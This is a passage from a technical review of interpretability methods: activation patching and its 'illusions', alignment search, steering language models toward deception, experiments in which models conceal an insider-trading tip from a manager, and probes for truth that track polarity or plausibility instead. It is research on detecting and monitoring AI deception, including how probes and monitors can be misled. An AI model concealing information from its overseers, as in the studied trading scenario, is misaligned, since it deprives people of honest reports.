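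Makelov and colleagues give an example of a network with three hidden units. On input *x*, the units have values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. On input 1, patching from input 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit, which normally carries the number, gives the same output, so the two patches can't be told apart by their outputs alone. A probe wouldn't distinguish them either, because the inputs also differ along the misleading direction.

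### The name-position experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs at a token position. The name movers read it in later layers. The MLP of layer 8 sits between these heads and the name movers, and the original study of the circuit had not found this block of 3,072 neurons important.

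They learned one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, adjusting each so that patching along it moved the model's preference as far as possible towards the wrong name. They then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Their main metric was the percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference, which averaged about 3.5 before patching. At 100% the model prefers neither name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

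| What the patch changed | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

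The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect the MLP's output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in these dimensions cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Both results fit the derivation above, with the removed part as *u*₁ and the remaining part as *u*₂.

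The residual-stream direction did much better on the same checks. Every dimension of the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers do not read, and the effect stayed almost as large. The direction was also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Searching for a direction can therefore work. The result here depended on the component, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token position must pass through the residual stream but can bypass the MLP.

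They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original, so evidently even an MLP that has learned nothing can supply such a direction. They found misleading directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL as well, and showed that edits made with ROME closely resemble this kind of intervention. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could insert false facts at almost any layer, regardless of where causal tracing had located the fact.

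### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they regard the directions it finds as discoveries about how a network distributes information.

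Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is a correct direction, because the third unit carries the number. But the output depends only on the projection of the hidden units onto (0, 2, 1). Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a patch with this vector has only 20% of the original effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

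The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling the remaining vector to unit length gives the full output of 5, so the correct direction passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because removing its ignored part also leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the correct direction in this network, although their 20% is partly an artefact of the vector's length. The length problem doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, since Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescaled the vectors in their code.

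Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. In their replication, the learned MLP direction produced the intended answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual-stream direction. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. They object to the logit-difference metric because a 50% fall can be trivial. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but doesn't change the answer.

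That objection is weaker here because the model was rarely so close to a tie. With an average logit difference of 3.5, it favours the right name at odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to an answer, and that three components with effects this large would together reverse the answer.

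The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups disagree about what counts as representing a concept, though neither concludes that the MLP normally carries name position. Wu and colleagues are interested in how interventions on a network control its output, and see no reason why the natural variation in activations should avoid directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues want a direction that carries the information when the model runs normally.

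The patch can also be described as exposing existing effects instead of creating a new one. In the derivation, (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2 both vary with the concept, and their effects on the output cancel. Patching along one of them removes the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent and that the choice between them is arbitrary in the three-unit network. They find cancellation implausible in real models because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair of directions.

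A researcher who only wants to change the output could accept either description. The difference matters more for monitoring the model, because a reading along *v* comes entirely from *u*₁, which the model ignores. The reading could stay the same while the information the model uses changes.

### Learned alignment and expressive maps

These experiments use distributed alignment search, which starts from a proposed algorithm. For the name task, the algorithm might compute whether the first or second name repeats, then output the other name. The researcher takes two sentences and works out what the algorithm would answer on one if its internal variable had the value from the other. The search then looks for a rotation of activation space such that swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates makes the network give that answer. The network's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange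 intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

A rotation assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. The general theory behind the method, causal abstraction, allows any reversible function from activations to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no further restriction, a suitable function exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

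- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, each input leaves a unique activation, so an unrestricted function can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the function performed.

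Sutter and colleagues note that their proof uses complete knowledge of the network to show that a perfect function exists, but does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned version would work on new inputs. They therefore tested learned functions on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The nonlinear functions were small reversible neural networks, and the proposed algorithm for the name task tracked the order of the names.

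These functions reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised models, although an untrained model cannot do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn it. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most expressive function was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations came close only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

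In a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, the attempt failed for one proposed algorithm, which stayed near 50% with every type of function. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the functions they used, because further experiments suggested that the information was present.

The dispute over probe capacity also applies to this method, which intervenes. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex to let the function be. Restricting the search to rotations offers limited protection, since Makelov and colleagues found their effect with a single direction in an MLP with random weights.

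### Steering deception

Patching requires the prompts to differ along the direction, but steering requires even less, because it adds a chosen amount whether or not they differ. In the two-dimensional example, adding *u*₂ would change the output even though *u*₂ never varies on its own. A steering effect therefore shows that the model responds to adding the direction to its activations, but not that they normally vary along it when the concept changes.

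The push can also affect behaviour through something other than the target concept. A direction for short answers would make a model leave out facts, which could look like deceptive omission. For many directions, a large enough push will damage the text, and damaged text also leaves out facts.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with directions from two kinds of deception. In instructed deception, the prompt tells the model to deceive, while in spontaneous deception it only gives the model a reason to. In one spontaneous case, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a worker was injured, and reporting the injury would bring heavy fines. Each direction was the average activation for deceptive responses minus the average for honest ones. Luikham added the directions at layers 19 to 32, and another language model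 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication, omission and coherence.

This example uses fabrication on spontaneous prompts because the unsteered scores are the same across Luikham's tables, whereas those for instructed prompts differ slightly. Without steering, the average fabrication score was 6.2, coherence was 100, and perplexity was 4.81. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Both deception directions come from the last token of the prompt.

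| Direction | Fabrication at −1 | Fabrication at +1 | Coherence at +1 | Perplexity at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 1.3 | 84.8 | 97 | 9.12 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 3.6 | 45.9 | 93 | 7.65 |
| Six random draws | 4.1–10.5 | 3.9–7.3 | Not reported | 5.19–5.32 |

Adding the instructed direction raised the score by 78.6 points. The largest change from any of the six random directions at +1 was 2.3 points. Ranking above all six random directions gives only *p* = 1/7, or 0.14, so the evidence comes from the size of the gap. Coherence stayed high, so it is unlikely that the judge was scoring garbled text as fabrication. This is good evidence that the model's tendency to fabricate depends on which direction Luikham added.

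However, the random directions do not fully control for disruption, because they barely changed perplexity, while the instructed direction of the same length nearly doubled it. A fairer comparison would increase the random directions' coefficient until perplexity matched. The random directions also do not test rival concepts. The instructed direction comes from prompts that tell the model either to answer honestly or to deceive by fabrication, so adding it may work much like adding the instruction. Luikham did not steer with directions for related concepts such as obedience or role-play.

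Subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 6.2 to 1.3, but there was little fabrication to remove. Luikham therefore looked separately at scenarios where the unsteered answer had scored at least 50. Subtracting the instructed direction brought 96.55% of these below 50, and subtracting the spontaneous direction brought 86.2% below 50, which would fit 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios. Random directions brought 35% below 50 on average. Without that control, a reader might credit the deception directions with every change, including those that steering along almost any direction would have caused.

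Disruption is easy to see in the omission results. Subtracting one direction, taken from the response tokens of spontaneous prompts, should have reduced omission. At a coefficient of −0.5, the omission score did fall, from 49.7 to 37.4, which was below the range for random directions. But at −1.5 it rose to 75.4, while coherence fell to 56 and perplexity reached 1,313. Adding the direction at +1.5 also raised the score, to 86.3, and a researcher who had tested only that coefficient would have seen the expected result. Since the score rose at both −1.5 and +1.5, the increases can't be due simply to more or less of the concept.

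The two fabrication directions at the last prompt token were also nearly perpendicular at layer 35, with a cosine of 0.052, although that layer is just beyond the ones Luikham steered. Steering with either direction increased fabrication, even though probes for spontaneous deception did little better than chance at that token. Steering can therefore succeed with very different directions, even at a position where a probe cannot reliably detect the concept, which makes it hard to call any one of them the model's deception direction.

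### A model's own objective

Changing how often a model deceives does not show why it does so. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) investigated the reason by changing prompts instead of activations. In his main scenario, an automated trader acts on a confidential tip about a merger, and a manager then asks whether it had received non-public information. He measured how Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each divided probability between the concealing and truthful answers before producing either. This avoids counting a false answer as a preference when random sampling happened to select it.

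The share for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen with a prompt in which Amy knew nothing about the trade's origin than with one in which she already knew about the tip. Shkolnikov concludes that the recipient's knowledge has a causal effect on the preference to conceal, as one would expect if the model were trying to mislead her. This is a stronger test than counting false statements, because the answers of a merely inaccurate model wouldn't be expected to depend on what Amy knew.

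The wording could also explain the effect. The sentence about Amy's knowledge adds that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public", which restates the truthful answer to her question and could make the model more likely to admit the tip regardless of what Amy knows. A better contrast would state that fact in both versions and vary only whether Amy had heard it. The effect also varied with the framing of the question, from 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions to only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov reports that a follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

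He also gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. If the model were pursuing that objective, this should have increased concealment when hiding the tip protected the gains and reduced it when hiding the tip forfeited them. Concealment increased in both cases, by 12 and 3 points in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. But the models often failed questions that checked whether they understood these payoffs, so he treats the comparison as exploratory.

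In a final experiment, some prompts gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal, and others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic increased concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so giving the model an objective and a motive was not equivalent to giving it the strategy. Even when the prompt included none of these, the model could have learned concealment from its training data.

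Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments identifies a deceptive objective belonging to the model, because the prompt, the training or the surrounding software could explain the behaviour. That is reasonable for his interventions, but if every objective acquired in training counts as external, no experiment on a trained model could show that an objective is the model's own. A persistent tendency to deceive would be dangerous even if it came from training, and researchers can test for persistence without deciding whether the objective belongs to the model.

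The same limit applies to steering. A direction that reliably turned concealment on and off could represent Amy's ignorance, Alpha's role, or the tactic in the prompt. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare it with directions for each.

### Controls for a direction

A random direction should have the same length as the direction under test, and the researcher should add it at the same layers, token positions and coefficient. The researcher needs at least 19 random directions to reach *p* = 0.05, even if the tested direction outperforms all of them. This control is easy to beat because, in the 8,192 dimensions of Luikham's model, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.011 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with any particular direction the model uses. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference between averages gives a more demanding comparison,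 because the resulting directions reflect how activations vary.

Comparison with random directions is not enough when a search has optimised the direction, because the search has tried many directions and kept one that worked. The researcher should run the same search where it ought to fail, for example in a component with random weights. The researcher could also search for a meaningless variable, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have already adapted these tasks to causal abstraction. For a direction within one component, two checks from Makelov and colleagues are also useful: patching the whole component, and patching the direction without the part that later layers ignore. If either change removes the effect, the model may not normally use that direction.

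The researcher can test rival concepts by building a direction for each one with the same method, using other pairs of prompts. In a study of deception, the rival concepts might be brevity, role-play, following an instruction, and the recipient already knowing the truth. The researcher then steers with each direction, scores every behaviour, and puts the scores in a table. If the brevity direction raised omission as much as the deception direction did, the omission score would be poor evidence for deception. Fabrication would be better evidence, because there is no obvious reason for a shorter answer to contain invented facts.

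The rival directions should also be compared at similar levels of disruption. Perplexity is one measure of disruption, but people should also read some of the answers, because automatic scores can make damaged text look more acceptable than it is. Among the answers that Luikham's judge model scored below 90 for coherence, the model's average score was about 50, while the human rater's was about 24.

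Tests of unrelated behaviour can show that a direction is too general. For example, the steered model could answer arithmetic questions or report on a factory with no problems to hide. If it also got the arithmetic wrong and invented details about the factory, the direction might represent error or invention in general. The researcher should repeat these tests with both signs and several coefficients, because a direction's effect can be specific at a small coefficient and disruptive at a large one, as it was for Luikham's omission direction.

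## Truth directions and what they turned out to track

Since at least 2022, researchers have looked for a truth direction, along which a language model's activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. Such a direction could help recover correct information from a model's activations when its output is wrong. Early results suggested that a truth direction exists and is easy to find. Later tests with planted words, negated sentences and unfamiliar tasks showed that probes for truth often detect something else.

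### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed finding truth without labels. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. Human labels have the same weakness on questions people can't judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search, instead relies on the logical rule that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong. They expected few other features of a model to follow this rule.

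The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text, so that a probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues treat as the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "no" text, training minimises

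loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

The loss doesn't determine which answers are true, because a probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and kept the more accurate one. They trained the probe without truth labels but used them to evaluate it, and with this rule the accuracy can't fall below 50%.

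Contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after the researchers balanced them between the two options, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. Training on Amazon product reviews alone gave an average of 71.8% on other datasets. Burns and colleagues put this result under the heading "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth", but in the text below they say only that models may have such a representation and that the method may approximately find it.

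One of their comparisons weakened the argument from logic. They used the direction along which the differences between paired texts' activations varied most (the top principal component). This method has no consistency term but scored 70.1%, so the consistency term added about one point. Most of the accuracy came from building the pairs and removing the effect of the last word.

### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

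Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise the loss. Take, for example, whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a probe gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

(*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

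The first term is *h* − *h*, and in the second term one of the two numbers is always 0. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it only detects whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe sorts them that way with the same loss. The proof replaces each probability p with 1 − p on every question where the two sortings disagree. It uses a corrected confidence term because the original favours low probabilities without justification.

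Like Sutter and colleagues' theorem on alignment functions, these proofs show that a suitable probe exists, but not that training will find it or that it can be linear. For example, there may be no direction in the activations that corresponds to an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

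One experiment used prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added to each at random. Without the added words, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With them, review accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. A supervised probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, so the activations still contained that information.

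This result is surprising for a linear probe. To get a low loss by detecting the word, the probe has to give a high probability to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana", and a low probability to the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive-or of the word and the answer, like the colour of a disc in Othello, and a linear probe can't compute it from the two separately. Chinchilla's activations must already have encoded the combination, although it has no obvious use.

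A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinion of each review at random and included it in the prompt, which ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

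In a further experiment, Alice classified texts by topic, and earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompts didn't give her opinion on the text being classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

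Farquhar and colleagues are careful not to repeat the mistake they criticise. They note that a probe that seems to predict Alice's explicit opinion may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, or which ending fits a text in which everyone copies Alice.

The experiments show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth, which leaves only the accuracy and the transfer between datasets as evidence. They don't show that Burns and colleagues' probes had found something as irrelevant as a banana, since nobody had planted anything in their data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the method's unstated assumption that, once the "yes" and "no" endings have been removed, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. Burns and colleagues had no labels that could favour truth during training, but they expected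 to find truth and interpreted the direction accordingly.

Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules, so adding more rules to the loss would not exclude them.

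### Negated statements

Supervised probes had a simpler problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each network on a topic it had not seen. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and added "not" to statements. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun", labeled true, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", labeled false.

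| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The scores in the middle column are lower, so these probes must have been detecting something that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and partly with falsehood in negated ones. Their predictions were not completely inverted, since a probe that ignored "not" altogether but was otherwise as accurate as before would have scored about 18%.

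Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably hadn't found a representation of truth, because they did badly even after training on negations. The last column is weaker evidence for this than the middle one. Its probes were trained on 550 negated statements about companies and, if the researchers used every statement, about 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the training data was negated. The data also included the affirmative version of every test statement, so a probe that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would be likely to get its negation wrong.

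### Truth and likely text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to find out what such probes detect. They used "truth" to mean only the factual accuracy of simple, uncontroversial statements. They wrote these statements from fixed templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Because a probe might instead detect how probable the text is, they measured how closely truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement.

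| Example | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 0.85 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". | 0.95 |
| The Spanish word "carne" does not mean "goat". | −0.89 |

The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false. Using affirmative and negated statements together therefore comes close to varying truth and probability independently. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so probability doesn't fully explain their success.

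They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether a statement about a Spanish word was true or false, and added a direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They normalised the effect like a patching score, so 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

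| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe. The other method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction influences the model.

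The last row weakens the causal evidence that these directions track truth. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, without any true or false statements, achieved most of the best score for making false statements look true. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest that it may come from the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the affirmative Spanish statements, which all the interventions in the table used. Repeating the interventions on the negated statements would show whether adding the direction makes the model accept true statements or merely probable ones.

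The patching experiment Marks and Tegmark used to choose where to intervene has the same problem. They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." This makes the statement true, but it also pairs two words that often occur together. They acknowledge this rival explanation, which they call "close association".

### A second direction

If a probe trained on affirmative statements gives reversed answers on negated ones, the activations could contain two relevant directions. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a general truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not", and a polarity-dependent direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones if affirmative but lower if negated. They report that a classifier based on these two directions separates simple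 true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

The table shows how this can invert a probe. Its statements lie 1 unit from the midpoint along the general direction and 2 units from it along the polarity-dependent one.

| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | −1 | −2 | −5 |
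| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher has only the two affirmative statements. Truth then can't be distinguished from the value on either direction, much as it couldn't be distinguished from the prescribed answer on Jayabahu's ally trials. The two activations differ by (2, 4). A probe with weights of 1 and 2 points the same way, and the last column gives its scores. It ranks the affirmative pair correctly (AUROC of 1) and the negated pair backwards (AUROC of 0).

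When all four statements are included, the average activation is (1, 0) for the true ones and (−1, 0) for the false ones. The polarity-dependent part cancels, so the difference between the averages points along the general direction alone. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better to other negated statements after training on statements about cities together with their negations.

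More generally, let *g* be the distance from the midpoint along the general direction and *s* the distance along the polarity-dependent one, and assume that the two are perpendicular. A probe that uses the difference of averages from affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of *g*² − *s*², so it inverts when *s* is larger than *g*. The direction that separates affirmative statements and the direction that separates negated ones have a cosine of

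(*g*² − *s*²) / (*g*² + *s*²).

This is −1 if only the polarity-dependent direction matters, 0 if both matter equally, and 1 if only the general one matters. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction.

The polarity-dependent direction is positive for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative for the two statements about Japan. It could therefore represent how strongly "Paris" is associated with the country, or whether the statement would be true without "not". In the second case, an inverted probe would still be detecting truth, but the truth of the statement without "not" rather than the statement the researcher labelled.

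### Early and middle layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the comparison at every layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. The same probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements about cities in layers 4 to 10, but it classified these well too in the middle layers.

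A researcher who had tested the probe only on affirmative statements would have seen no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6. Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. If these shares are proportional to *s*² and *g*², the formula predicts inverted answers at layer 7, chance performance at layer 12 and correct answers later, which matches the probes' results.

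Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed. They chose it because true and false statements were most clearly separated there relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This explains the early layers well, but their claim that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is loosely worded. Polarity is only whether the statement contains "not". A probe that detected only polarity would give all affirmative statements about the same score, so its result would be near 0.5 on both datasets instead of near 1 on one and near 0 on the other.

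The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of a larger but older model, and their probes still did badly on negations. The model may not have combined "not" with the claim in a form a probe could learn from affirmative examples.

### Two verdicts on transfer

Two papers from June 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether truth directions found on one task work on others, though their experiments differed in almost every respect. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that they mostly don't, while Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that they do in sufficiently capable models.

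| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | The model's own answers to questions | Factual statements from existing datasets |
| Label | Whether a judge model accepts the answer | Whether the statement is true |
| Tasks tested | General knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics | Negation, "and", "or", and question answering |
| Models | Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
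| Layers | The last, and one at 75% of the depth | The one with the clearest separation |
| Standard for transfer | A probe trained on the test task | An AUROC above 0.5 |

The difference in the last row alone could produce a disagreement. Suppose a probe trained on another task has an AUROC of 0.65 on the test task, and a probe trained on the test task itself has 0.85. Bao and colleagues would count this as successful transfer, while Azizian and colleagues would count it as a large loss. Bao and colleagues' more lenient standard is enough to test whether a probe inverts on negations, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass it and be of little use for detecting errors.

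The labels also measure different things. If a model gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false fact, a probe that perfectly read what the model represents as true would mark the answer as true, but Azizian and colleagues' label marks it as an error. Their probes do better if they detect signs of uncertainty, and the researchers describe the probes as a way to estimate it. A model may be wrong because it was never trained on text about an obscure person or because it made a calculation error, but there is little reason to expect the same signal in both cases.

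Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred well between similar tasks, such as the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA and NQ, whose probe directions had a cosine above 0.7. For most other pairs the cosine was below 0.5, which they loosely call nearly orthogonal. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be evidence that two directions have something in common.

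Low cosines are also weak evidence of separate truth signals because two probes could point in different directions even if the model represents truth along one. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression tilts a probe away from the feature's direction to avoid interference from other features. Topics and formats differ between tasks, so the tilt could differ too. Across pairs of tasks, the cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy a probe lost, so Azizian and colleagues go too far when they call it the cause of the loss.

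Their tests of mixed training are stronger evidence because they don't depend on comparing angles. Probes trained on all tasks except one did substantially worse on the remaining task than probes trained on it. Even the best combination of the directions from the other six tasks didn't match the probes trained on that task. These probes therefore found no single direction that tracks the correctness of a model's own answers across all seven tasks.

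Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. By their standard, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for an inconsistency in the model. But Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong and the probes partway between inverted and correct answers. Some of the failures in the smaller models may come from the choice of layer.

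They also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. But a direction that tracks close association would show the same gap, because a random network hasn't learned which words go together.

### The remaining readings

The easiest interpretation to test is that a probe tracks plausibility, meaning how probable the words are. This can explain a probe that does well on affirmative statements and gets negated ones backwards, but not one that gets both right. Poulis and colleagues report a result that is especially hard to explain this way. They trained a probe only on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on three sets of statements about cities: affirmative, negated, and pairs joined by "and". Its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96. For the average to be that high, the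 probe must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated set, where improbable statements tend to be true, even if it was perfect on the other two.

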